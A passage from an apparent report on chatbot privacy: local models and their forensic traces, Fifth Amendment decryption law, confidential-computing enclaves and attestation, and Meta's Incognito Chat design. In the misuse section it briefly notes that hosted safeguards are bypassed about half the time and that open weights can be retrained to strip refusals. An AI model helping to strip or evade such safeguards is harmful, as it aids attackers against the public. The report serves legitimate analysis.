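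The best open-weight models are close behind the cloud services, but they are too large for almost anyone to run at home. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap on Epoch's index of overall capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, as much memory as nearly ninety 16 GB laptops have.

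Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The card has 32 GB of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model even at 4 bits, and most laptops can hold much less. A fair guess is that an ordinary laptop at the end of 2026 will lag by a year or more, and a phone by longer.

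How much a local model's weaker performance matters depends on the conversation. R.K.C., the teenager whose ChatGPT history went to Meta's lawyers, had asked what a parent meant by a remark, and a year-old model could have answered that. Someone who wants help with a long legal document or a large program would notice the difference. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a compromise in which a small local model works with a larger one in a protected cloud.

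### What stays on the computer

When a model runs locally, the provider has no copy of the conversation, but the program that runs the model (the runner) may save one. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested how much an investigator could recover from three popular runners. Murtuza entered ten prompts on each clean virtual machine, running Windows 11 or Ubuntu Linux, then shut it down normally and searched a copy of its disk.

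LM Studio, which has a chat window like ChatGPT's, left the most data behind. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all the model's replies, with times and settings intact. The program saves each conversation as a readable text file in the user's home folder, with a filename that encodes the conversation's start time to the millisecond. It also keeps copies of documents the user attaches and the text it extracts from them, which may remain after the user deletes the chat. LM Studio separately stores requests that other programs send to the model, which never appear in the chat window.

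Murtuza used Ollama's history file to recover every prompt typed at the command line, but none of the replies. The file omits prompts sent through other programs, although Ollama's server log may include them if the user has turned on detailed logging.

llama.cpp, the engine inside both of the other runners, saves the least. If the user includes the prompt in the command that starts the program, the operating system's command history usually keeps it. If the user starts the program first and then chats, Murtuza found no prompts in that history. An investigator would then have to copy the computer's working memory while the program was running, or hope that the operating system had moved some of that memory to the disk.

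Murtuza assumed that investigators had full access to the machine and that its owner had not used disk encryption or tried to destroy evidence. The results therefore show what the 2025 versions of these programs wrote to disk, but police with a locked and encrypted laptop might get none of it. Murtuza also found that the programs easiest to use tend to keep the fullest records, so a person who chose a local model for privacy may have a complete record of their conversations on the disk without realizing it.

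A backup service that copies the home folder also sends LM Studio's conversations to the backup company. Police can then use a warrant to get them from that company instead of the user, unless only the user holds the encryption key.

A local model that searches the web or opens an online calendar sends pieces of the conversation to those services, as a cloud chatbot does. Someone might discuss a pregnancy with the model for an hour without creating a log outside the device, but if the model searched for a drug's effects in the first trimester, the search company would record the query, and investigators could find it with a reverse warrant.

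### How the demand reaches the user

Litigants and police have to seek the logs from the user because there is no provider to ask. R.K.C. would have had to hand over the same questions even if a local model had answered them.

The user also becomes the record keeper. If the software running the model has never saved conversations, the user has none to produce. But once users expect a lawsuit, they have a duty to preserve any history that exists, and they can't blame a company's 30-day deletion schedule if it disappears. The other side can also question them under oath about what they typed. A party to a civil case may refuse to answer if the answer could incriminate them, but the Supreme Court allows judges and juries to hold that silence against them.

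Police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they take from someone they have just arrested, as the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014). Once they have a warrant, they can try to break in with commercial tools such as Cellebrite and Graykey. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Compelled Decryption Primer* (2025) suggests that police can probably get into most devices without the owner's help. The association has a reason to emphasize this, since it argues that courts shouldn't order a suspect to unlock a device that police can open themselves.

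If the tools fail, police may ask a court to order the owner to unlock the device. The Fifth Amendment protects people from compelled self-incrimination only when the compelled act is "testimonial," meaning that it communicates something from the person's mind. Lawyers often cite an analogy from a 1988 Supreme Court dissent, in which the government may demand the key to a strongbox but not the combination to a wall safe.

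Courts have generally treated a passcode like the combination to a safe. In *State v. Valdez* (2023), the Utah Supreme Court held that telling police a passcode is testimony. It rejected the prosecutors' argument that a passcode is "entirely functional" and that revealing it is no different from handing over a physical key.

Prosecutors can still obtain an order to unlock a device under the "foregone conclusion" exception, which applies when the government already knows the facts that unlocking would reveal. NACDL describes a persistent split among courts over what the government has to know. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit requires it to show "with reasonable particularity" that the files exist, are on the device and are accessible to the suspect. A federal trial court in California required only clear and convincing evidence that the suspect could unlock the phone. The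 Illinois Supreme Court also applied the exception to a phone's passcode in *People v. Sneed* (2023), so police there can obtain an order that a Utah court might refuse.

The choice of test matters especially for local models. When someone uses a cloud chatbot, police can learn from the provider's account records that conversations exist. A local model leaves no such records, so under the Eleventh Circuit's test police may be unable to show that there are any chats on the laptop without another source, such as a witness. In one federal case, a relative had seen the defendant open illegal images on the encrypted device, and the appeals court found that this was enough. Under the California test, police need to prove only that the laptop belongs to the suspect and that the suspect knows the passcode.

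The Congressional Research Service's *Catch Me If You Scan* noted in 2020 that courts tended to protect passwords more than biometric locks, such as fingerprints and faces, and called this counterintuitive. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that using a suspect's fingerprint to open a phone required no mental effort and resembled a blood draw, according to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*. The District of Columbia Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown* in January 2025. Arnold & Porter's *When Your Fingers Do the Talking* (2025) explains that the key fact was that an agent had told the suspect to open the phone rather than pressing the suspect's finger onto it. So the outcome may depend on what an officer says, as well as on which court hears the case.

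Wiping a device instead of unlocking it can itself lead to criminal charges. In January 2025, border agents stopped Sam Tunick, a protester, at Atlanta's airport. Tunick gave them a "duress" passcode, which erases the phone when entered. Federal prosecutors charged Tunick with destroying property (Cushing, 2026, *Protester Charged With Destroying Property*).

### Google's precedent

Google has already moved a heavily subpoenaed type of data from its servers to its users' phones. Its Location History feature let people look back at where they had been, and Google used to store the records centrally. Geofence warrants worked because the company could search all users' records at once.

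In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on each user's phone and encrypt any backup so that "no one can read it, including Google." It also cut the default retention period from 18 months to three. Emptywheel's blog post *Google Kills the Geofence Capability* quotes the announcement and cites Forbes as reporting that Google made the change so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants. EFF, a digital-rights group, had been asking for the change for years. According to the news site The Record, Google has kept all Location History on users' devices since July 2025 and cannot respond to these warrants.

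Police lost a useful source of evidence. They and others objected that some cases might go unsolved or take longer to investigate, Witley reported for Bloomberg Law. Emptywheel pointed out that this kind of data could also show how many people had converged on the US Capitol during the January 2021 attack. But no general American law required Google to keep a searchable database for investigators, and the company was free to redesign its product.

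The change couldn't undo earlier disclosures, including the one at issue in *Chatrie*. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said it was unknown whether Google would still have readable location data from its other products (reproduced in EPIC's *Bloomberg Law*, 2023). According to Google's terms, searches and other apps might still supply a user's location after the user turned off Location History. Police who seize and unlock a person's phone can still look for the history stored there.

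If everyone ran chatbots locally, police could no longer search across all users' conversations. No company could identify a user from two prompts, as Homeland Security agents asked OpenAI to do, and police would have to know whose computer to search before they began. Google's users lost little when their location history moved to their phones, because a phone can store a list of places as well as a server can. But a chatbot company that moved its service onto phones would have to offer a much weaker model and give customers that model's weights.

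### Misuse that no provider can see

OpenAI was able to report the Palm Beach County user because it could read the conversations. When a model runs on someone's own computer, its developer can't see threats, close the account or review what the user asked last month. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall or repair the copies that people already have. Anyone with the weights can also leave out filters that run alongside the model, and can retrain the model to weaken the refusals its developer built in.

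The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries, found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Some attacks took down victims' services, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further attacks, according to the NCSC passage quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026).

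The NCSC's evidence is limited. The agency said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. It named both open models and illegally resold access to hosted ones, without saying how much each contributed. An attacker can also run an open model on a rented server, so these incidents show a downside of releasing weights more than of people chatting with models on their laptops.

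In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that monitoring by providers can solve the problem. He argues that AI companies can make their models refuse harmful requests or report users to the authorities, but that people will pass around open models that do neither. He thinks that reporting "could buy us a few months at best." On this view, taking private local models away from ordinary users would do little to stop attackers, who already have the files.

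Schneier goes too far in calling models that run on people's own computers "just as good" as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are many months behind. The estimate of a few months is better supported, since it matches the average lag of the largest open-weight models. Hosted safeguards are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found in a November update that sophisticated attackers could bypass them about half the time with ten attempts.

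Some people with something to hide still use monitored models, even though anyone can use an unmonitored one. The administrator of the dark-web abuse sites and the man in Palm Beach County both used ChatGPT, although free local models were available to them. Monitoring by providers catches people like them, but it will catch fewer as local models become better and easier to install.

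## How a chip can hide a conversation from the server's owner

Running a model at home keeps conversations away from the provider, but the model must be small enough for the user's own machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, lets people use a large model on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read their prompts. It is a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and isolated from the owner during use.

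The user's device encrypts the prompt, and only code inside the enclave can decrypt it. The model runs there on the decrypted text, so its answers are as good as they would be elsewhere. The enclave then encrypts the reply before sending it back. If the design works, the company that runs the server has no readable conversation to give police, though it may still have metadata.

### Closing the server's memory to its owner

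Cloud companies usually run several customers' software on one server. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and any administrator who controls it can read every virtual machine's memory. During inference, that memory holds the prompt, the reply and the model's weights in plaintext, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

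Intel and AMD both sell server processors that prevent the hypervisor from reading a protected virtual machine's data in memory. Intel's technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and the current version of AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The key stays inside the processor, where neither the hypervisor nor the server's main operating system can get it, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

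Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the hypervisor still manages the memory. It could restore an old copy of some data or swap two blocks to make the protected software misbehave, so the hardware also detects such changes. The hardware also disables debugging tools, which an administrator could otherwise use to pause and inspect the program. The owner can still switch off the virtual machine, so a TEE doesn't guarantee that the service stays available.

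SGX, an older Intel technology, protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine, as TDX does. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, found TDX considerably easier to use because it runs ordinary Linux software. However, TDX users must trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine, which contains far more code that could have a flaw.

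### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. Data sent from the processor to the GPU leaves the processor's enclave, so the GPU needs its own protection. Nvidia first offered this in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and continued it in the newer Blackwell generation.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the CPU and GPU exchange data. At startup, software in the protected virtual machine and firmware on the GPU agree on a key that stays secret even if someone intercepts the exchange. The virtual machine encrypts the data with that key and leaves it in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the hypervisor can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext, decrypts it in its own protected memory and runs the model. Results return the same way. Each message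 carries a tag that exposes any change to it, and both chips count messages so they can detect one that has been recorded and sent again.

In confidential mode the GPU also shuts its debugging port and turns off its performance counters, because an attacker could infer what the chip is processing from patterns in its activity. Biderman and colleagues describe the H100's own memory as encrypted, but Chrapek and colleagues report that it is not and that Blackwell chips add this protection.

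The largest models need several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results over a fast link called NVLink. Hopper machines send this traffic unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt it, and up to eight can work inside one protected virtual machine. Eight B200s, a common Blackwell model, have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, barely enough to hold the compressed weights of Kimi K3, one of the biggest open models. Nvidia says its next generation, Vera Rubin, can join 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single protected system.

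### How the user's device checks the server

None of this helps if the user's device encrypts the prompt for the wrong computer. A dishonest provider could log everything on an ordinary server and call it an enclave. Remote attestation is meant to prevent that through a signed statement from the hardware that shows a distant device which code is running inside a TEE.

The signature depends on a private key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Nvidia fuses this key into each GPU at the factory, and software never has access to it, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026). The manufacturer also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

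As the protected software loads, the system computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash that identifies that exact software. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. The measurement starts at zero, and the system updates it before each new component runs:

new value = hash(old value, next component)

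If the server loads firmware, then an operating system, then the program that runs the model, the final measurement is

hash(hash(hash(0, firmware), operating system), model program)

If the provider adds a line to the model program that saves every prompt, the last step gives a different result. The provider can't restore the old value by loading something else afterward, because that would require finding a component that hashes to one particular string. SHA-384, a common hash function, has 2³⁸⁴ possible outputs, and no published method of finding such a component does much better than guessing.

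The user's device and the server then go through these steps:

1. The device sends the server a fresh random number.
2. Code in the enclave creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the enclave's memory, and the public key can go to anyone.
3. The processor issues a quote, a signed document containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's public key. On Intel chips, a small separate enclave signs it with a key that the chip's built-in key has certified.
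4. The device follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and checks that none has been revoked. It confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, that the firmware is recent and that debugging is off. It also compares the measurement with the value for software that the user has decided to trust.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it.

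Without the random number, a provider could keep an old quote from a genuine enclave and present it after changing the software. The quote also has to include the public key. Otherwise, the provider could pass along a genuine quote but supply its own key, then decrypt the prompt that the user's device encrypted with it.

The GPU goes through a similar check, usually run by software in the protected virtual machine. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The software sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a report signed with a key that it creates at startup and certifies with its built-in key. The software checks with Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for the GPU's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report. The processor's quote covers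 this software, so the user's device can rely on the result.

In a prototype by Biderman and colleagues, the checks on both chips added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, including the time needed to contact Microsoft's and Nvidia's verification services. Later messages in the same chat did not need the checks.

The prototype also created new keys for every session. Police or the provider could record the encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, but once the enclave has discarded a session's keys, nobody can use them to decrypt the recording, even with a court order.

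### What a valid quote does not prove

A valid quote proves that genuine hardware is running particular software and that this software holds a particular key, but it doesn't prove that the software is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of a trusted computer the condition that the program itself must be correctly constructed. A chip will also sign the measurement of a program that sends a copy of every prompt to the provider's archive.

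Somebody therefore has to read the source code to confirm that it keeps no copies, and check that the running program was built from that code. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file. Outsiders can then calculate the expected measurement. Few users will do this, so services that rely on enclaves publish approved measurements in a public log for specialists to inspect.

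Schambach and colleagues describe software that passes attestation but still lets an administrator in. Many cloud companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can use an ordinary maintenance command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with full control of it. The hardware keeps the hypervisor out, but the administrator enters through software that the enclave was built to run. Their remedy is to release decryption keys only to the application, after a separate check of its code, and to remove the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

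Where decryption happens also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which the provider's ordinary servers decrypt the prompt and then pass it to the enclave. Even if the enclave is flawless, the provider has already had the plaintext and could have logged it. Only encryption from the user's device all the way to the enclave prevents this.

Alternatively, the device can encrypt the prompt with help from a key management service whose policy allows decryption only for an approved enclave. This is weaker than using the key in the enclave's attestation quote, because whoever controls the service can edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder with an administrator's account could gain access to model weights this way "with a simple policy edit". The same weakness would apply to chats, and a court could order the company to make the edit.

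### How much speed it costs

Few companies would use an enclave that made chatbots much slower. Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of H100s for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests of two Blackwell models for Phala, which sells confidential computing. The table compares their results with others. Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a server handles per second.

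| Study | Hardware and model | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15% and 17% (published as 17.7% and 21.1%) |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | About 26–39% (published as 35–63%) |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
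| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned software, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% and 3% |
| Nvidia | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | 13–27% |

Two rows need adjusting for comparison. Wang and colleagues divided the difference in speed by the slower, confidential speed, which gives a larger percentage loss than dividing by the normal speed. Schambach and colleagues appear to have done the same. At the largest workload, they report 35.0 percent worse throughput and a 35.2 percent longer wait between tokens, but a wait that much longer corresponds to a throughput loss of about 26 percent.

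The ETH Zurich team ran Llama 2 on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with and without confidential mode. The throughput lost to confidential mode shrank from 7.5 to 4.4 percent as the GPU handled more conversations at once and longer prompts. The team also ran the model in enclaves on Intel processors with no GPU, where throughput fell by less than 10 percent on a single processor. These processors were cheaper for light workloads, where a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token, but this advantage disappeared as the workload grew. Models too big for one processor's memory also slowed down much more.

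Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first word of a reply in confidential mode, but their test exaggerates the delay users would normally notice. They sent ten requests a second to a Mistral server that never completed more than about one and a half a second in their other test. Requests piled up, and the average wait was more than four and a half minutes even without confidential mode. The added delay came mostly from a slightly slower server working through a long queue.

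### Why larger workloads lose less

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost normal speed. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, ran at 99.8 percent of their usual speed. The delay comes from communication between the chips.

To produce a token, the processor sends the GPU a series of small jobs, called kernels. In confidential mode it must send each instruction over an encrypted channel, which Asad and Grunseid found adds about 12 microseconds. A 9-billion-parameter model on one B200 needed about 185 instructions to produce the next token in each of eight conversations. The added time for each round was therefore roughly

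185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A round that normally took 4.5 milliseconds now took about 6.8, and throughput fell by a third. But the 2.2-millisecond delay stays about the same when the GPU has more to do in each round. If a larger model or more simultaneous conversations made the round last 22 milliseconds, the delay would add only 10 percent.

This explains much of the spread in the table. Schambach and colleagues used a small model with prompts and replies of only 128 tokens, which makes the fixed delay a large share of the total. Nvidia used a model with 397 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues also found that the loss shrank with model size on an H100, from 22 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 0.3 percent for one with 32 billion. However, their losses rose significantly once the GPU handled 32 or more conversations together, which doesn't fit this explanation.

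Software can remove much of the delay by bundling the instructions for a whole round into one. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Standard software also makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the processor, which Asad and Grunseid fixed by moving the transfer to a background task. With these changes, the loss on a single GPU fell to about 1 percent. That test used a much larger model than the test that showed a loss of 34 to 39 percent, so the changes may not account for all of the improvement.

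Encryption between GPUs slows the NVLink connection by roughly 10 to 18 percent, and software can't remove this slowdown. It matters most while the model reads the prompt, so longer replies spread the delay over more tokens. On eight B200s, the overall slowdown was 14 percent for replies of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for replies of 2,048. Starting a server also takes longer, because the weights must pass through the encrypted channel. Yin and Wang found that loading a model took 34 times as long as usual.

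Many of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Nvidia sells the chips, Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and Intel supplied hardware for the ETH Zurich study. The low figures are still believable for a large AI company, which serves big models to many people at once and has the resources to tune its software. A small company using standard software will probably lose more throughput. A 5 percent loss requires buying about 5 percent more GPUs to serve the same users, while a 35 percent loss requires buying 54 percent more.

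### Protecting the model from theft

AI companies have their own reason to pay for enclaves, which is to protect their models' weights. These are among their most valuable assets, and during inference they are stored in the same memory as the prompts. An enclave can protect the weights from the cloud company, other customers on the server and anyone who breaks in.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a procedure for protecting a model's weights that is much like the one for prompts, except that the AI company, rather than the user, checks the enclave. The company stores the weights in encrypted form. When the enclave starts, it sends a quote to the service that holds the decryption key. If the measurement in the quote is on the approved list, the service encrypts that key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The weights are then readable only inside the enclave.

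A 2024 report from the research organization RAND defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable governments, and RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for both. At those levels, the enclave has to generate and keep the encryption key itself. The design can even stop the AI company's staff from reading the weights, which would protect against a bribed or coerced employee.

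This kind of chip also lets AI companies sell models that run on servers they don't control. A bank may refuse to send its data to an AI company's cloud, while the AI company may refuse to put its weights on the bank's servers. Nvidia now publishes a standard design that lets the customer run the model on its own premises without being able to copy it. IT-Online reports that Google uses Nvidia's technology to offer its Gemini models this way, and Nvidia lists SpaceXAI and Dell as also using it to protect weights. Any chat logs then stay with the customer, as they often do under zero data retention.

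This commercial interest should make enclaves more common than demand for private chat alone would. Once a company has bought suitable chips and tuned its software to protect the weights, it has already paid much of the cost of protecting conversations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the two kinds of protection are independent. A company can protect its weights and still decrypt and log every prompt before it reaches the enclave. Users therefore can't tell whether their chats are private from an announcement that a chatbot runs on "confidential computing".

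### Who the user still has to trust

With a well-built enclave, users no longer have to trust the server operators to stay out of their chats, but they still have to trust several other parties.

- Intel or AMD, and usually Nvidia, design the chips, write their firmware and control the certificates. Someone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could forge quotes for enclaves that don't exist.
- The authors of the enclave's software include the developers of its operating system and of every library it uses. A bug in any of them could let an attacker in.
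- Whoever compiles that software could slip something into it, unless others can reproduce the build.
- The maker of the app on the user's device writes the code that checks the quote. This is often the provider itself. An app that skips the check, or sends a second copy of the prompt elsewhere, defeats the whole design.
- The company that owns the building has physical access to the machines. Nvidia's confidential mode is designed to resist basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between two chips, but the company explicitly excludes sophisticated ones.

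Users can also end up having to trust the cloud company. Biderman and colleagues set out to build a chat service that didn't require this, and they ran their demonstration on Azure because it offered confidential GPUs. But Azure's virtual machines included closed-source code that the researchers couldn't inspect, so, as they acknowledged, anyone using the demonstration had to trust Microsoft.

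## Cloud AI services built so that the provider cannot read the chat

An enclave keeps the server's owner from reading a prompt, but the owner could still record which account sent it, swap in software that makes copies, or send one suspect's traffic to a compromised machine. A private chat service needs several other safeguards to prevent this. Apple, Google and Meta have each built such a service for their own AI features, and smaller companies sell them too. This approach is sometimes called end-to-end encrypted inference, meaning that the provider never holds readable content, but privacy groups dispute whether the name fits.

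### Hiding who is asking

An ordinary web request carries the user's network address, which police can often trace to a household or phone. To hide this address from the provider, the user's device sends the request through an Oblivious HTTP relay run by an independent company. The device first encrypts the request so that only the provider's gateway can open it. The relay cannot read the content. It removes the address and forwards the rest to the gateway.

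This works only if the two companies don't compare records. The relay might log that a certain address sent 2,140 bytes at 9:14:03, and the gateway might log that a request of that size arrived a moment later. Someone with both sets of logs could try to match them, and a court could demand both.

The provider also has to keep out strangers and limit heavy use, which it would normally do by making people log in. Anonymous credentials let a device prove that it belongs to a legitimate user without revealing which one. The provider signs a token for the device without seeing it, and the device presents the token later. Apple's version uses RSA signatures, in which the provider publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The device picks a random token *m* and a random blinding number *r*. "Mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*.

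1. The device sends *m* × *r*ᵉ mod *N*.
2. The provider raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r* mod *N*.
3. The device divides out *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*.

In a small example, *N* is 33, *e* is 3, *d* is 7, the token is 5 and the blinding number is 2. The device sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 mod 33. The provider computes 7⁷ mod 33, which is 28, and the device halves that to get 14. When the device later presents 5 and 14, the provider can check that 14³ mod 33 is 5. It can't tell whose token this is, because it saw only 7 and 28 during signing, and other tokens with other blinding numbers would have given the same pair. Real values of *N* have more than 600 digits. Meta's credentials use different mathematics for the same purpose.

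A dishonest provider could identify users by giving each one a different public key. Devices therefore need a way to get the same keys as everybody else. Meta distributes its keys through Fastly, an internet infrastructure company that also runs Meta's relay, and Apple publishes its relay keys in a public log.

### Making a change of software visible

Attestation shows the user's device which software a server is running, but not whether that software is acceptable. If the provider sent each phone a list of approved measurements, it could add a spying version to one person's list. A transparency log is a public, append-only list of approved software measurements, which makes secret software changes detectable. The app sends nothing unless the server can prove that its measurement is in the log. The provider can still approve bad software, but it has to list that software in the public log,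 where researchers may find it.

The strongest logs use a structure called a Merkle tree. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the operator publishes a single value, the root:

hash(hash(*a*, *b*), hash(*c*, *d*))

Changing or removing any entry changes the root, so anyone who has saved the old entries and root can detect whether the operator has rewritten those entries in the log. To prove that *a* is in the log, the operator supplies *b* and hash(*c*, *d*), and the device recalculates the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

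Meta's log for WhatsApp is simpler, according to its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each measurement with the time and a sequence number, without a Merkle tree. Outsiders can download the latest numbers and times, but they rely more on Cloudflare to keep the list honestly.

### Taking away the administrators' tools

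Engineers usually fix a server by logging in remotely and reading its logs, and both can expose prompts. Meta has disabled remote logins on the virtual machines that handle private chats. A log message can leave one of these machines only if it matches a pattern on an approved list. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta can't loosen it without changing the measurement.

Unfiltered logs exist inside the virtual machine, where staff can't reach them. The machine can export logs freely during startup, before it creates the key that users' phones will rely on, but it can't return to that stage afterward. Staff can still collect measurements such as processor load and run a small set of diagnostic commands. Meta limits how often they can do some of this, because frequent measurements might reveal something about the text a machine is processing.

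### Keeping one user from being singled out

Suppose an attacker controls one of a service's 1,000 servers. If the attacker could send a chosen person's chats there, one server would be enough. To prevent this, these services pick the server without knowing whose request it is. The chosen person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the bad server in any session. The chance of reaching it at least once in *s* sessions is

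1 − 0.999ˢ

which is about 10 percent after 100 sessions. The attacker could improve these odds by making the honest servers fail until the phone happened to try the bad one. That is presumably why Meta strictly limits retries and sets a minimum number of servers to choose from.

Meta calls this property non-targetability. It also makes wiretapping one named person harder, because Meta would have to compromise the whole service to be sure of capturing that person's chats.

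### One message through Incognito Chat

Meta first described Private Processing in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), when it planned to use the system for tasks such as summarizing messages. WhatsApp already encrypted messages between people so that Meta couldn't read them, but questions to the company's chatbot, Meta AI, still reached its servers in readable form. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. Incognito Chat runs conversations with the chatbot through Private Processing and accepts only text.

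Suppose someone opens an incognito chat and asks whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant.

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta, which works only a limited number of times, and fetches the gateway's public key from Fastly.
2. The phone encrypts the credential and a request to connect, and sends them to Fastly's relay. The relay strips off the network address and passes the rest to Meta's gateway.
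3. The gateway checks the credential and picks a server according to region and how busy the machines are.
4. The enclave on that server creates a fresh pair of keys. It returns an attestation report signed by the AMD processor, along with Cloudflare's signatures on the software's measurements.
5. The app checks the report against values that Meta has built into it, including AMD's root key and the oldest acceptable firmware. It also checks a list of withdrawn software, which Meta reissues every three hours. If any check fails, the question never leaves the phone.
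6. The phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the enclave hold. It includes all the earlier turns of the chat, because the server has kept none of them.
7. Software in the enclave decrypts the question and passes it to the language model, which runs in another enclave. The two enclaves check each other's attestation first. Safety classifiers may also examine the text without reporting the result to Meta.
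8. The reply comes back encrypted, and the server discards its working data. When the user leaves the chat, the conversation disappears from the app too.

In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, law professors Christakis and Swire (2026) compare Meta's system with other companies' temporary chats, which still reach the provider in plaintext. They write that Meta "cannot be compelled to produce what does not exist on its servers." If the system works as Meta describes, that is true of the conversation itself, but other records may exist.

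| Who may have records | What they could hand over | What they don't have |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | Network address, time and size of relayed requests | The text |
| Meta's account system | When an account obtained credentials | Which requests used them |
| Meta's gateway | Time, size and chosen server; sometimes the network address | The text and the account |
| Meta's ordinary servers and a search company | The wording of web searches | The account behind them |
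| The user | An open chat, or a report saved on the phone | |

The gateway sometimes has the network address because the relay is certain to be used only while Meta's system picks a server. After that, messages may go directly to the enclave, depending on the feature.

Web searches are the largest gap. If a response requires current information, the model sends a search query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters per prompt, so each prompt can send up to 500 characters drawn from a private conversation outside the enclave. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn searching off. But a query that contains a name or an unusual combination of facts might still identify someone.

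The saved report comes from an optional WhatsApp feature that records what the app sent to Private Processing, what it received back and the attestation details. The feature lets users and researchers check Meta's claims, but it also leaves a log that police could find on the phone.

### What the auditors checked

Meta hired two security companies to examine Private Processing before it launched. Trail of Bits spent six engineer-weeks on the infrastructure and four on the code of the application and its virtual machines. It found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity.

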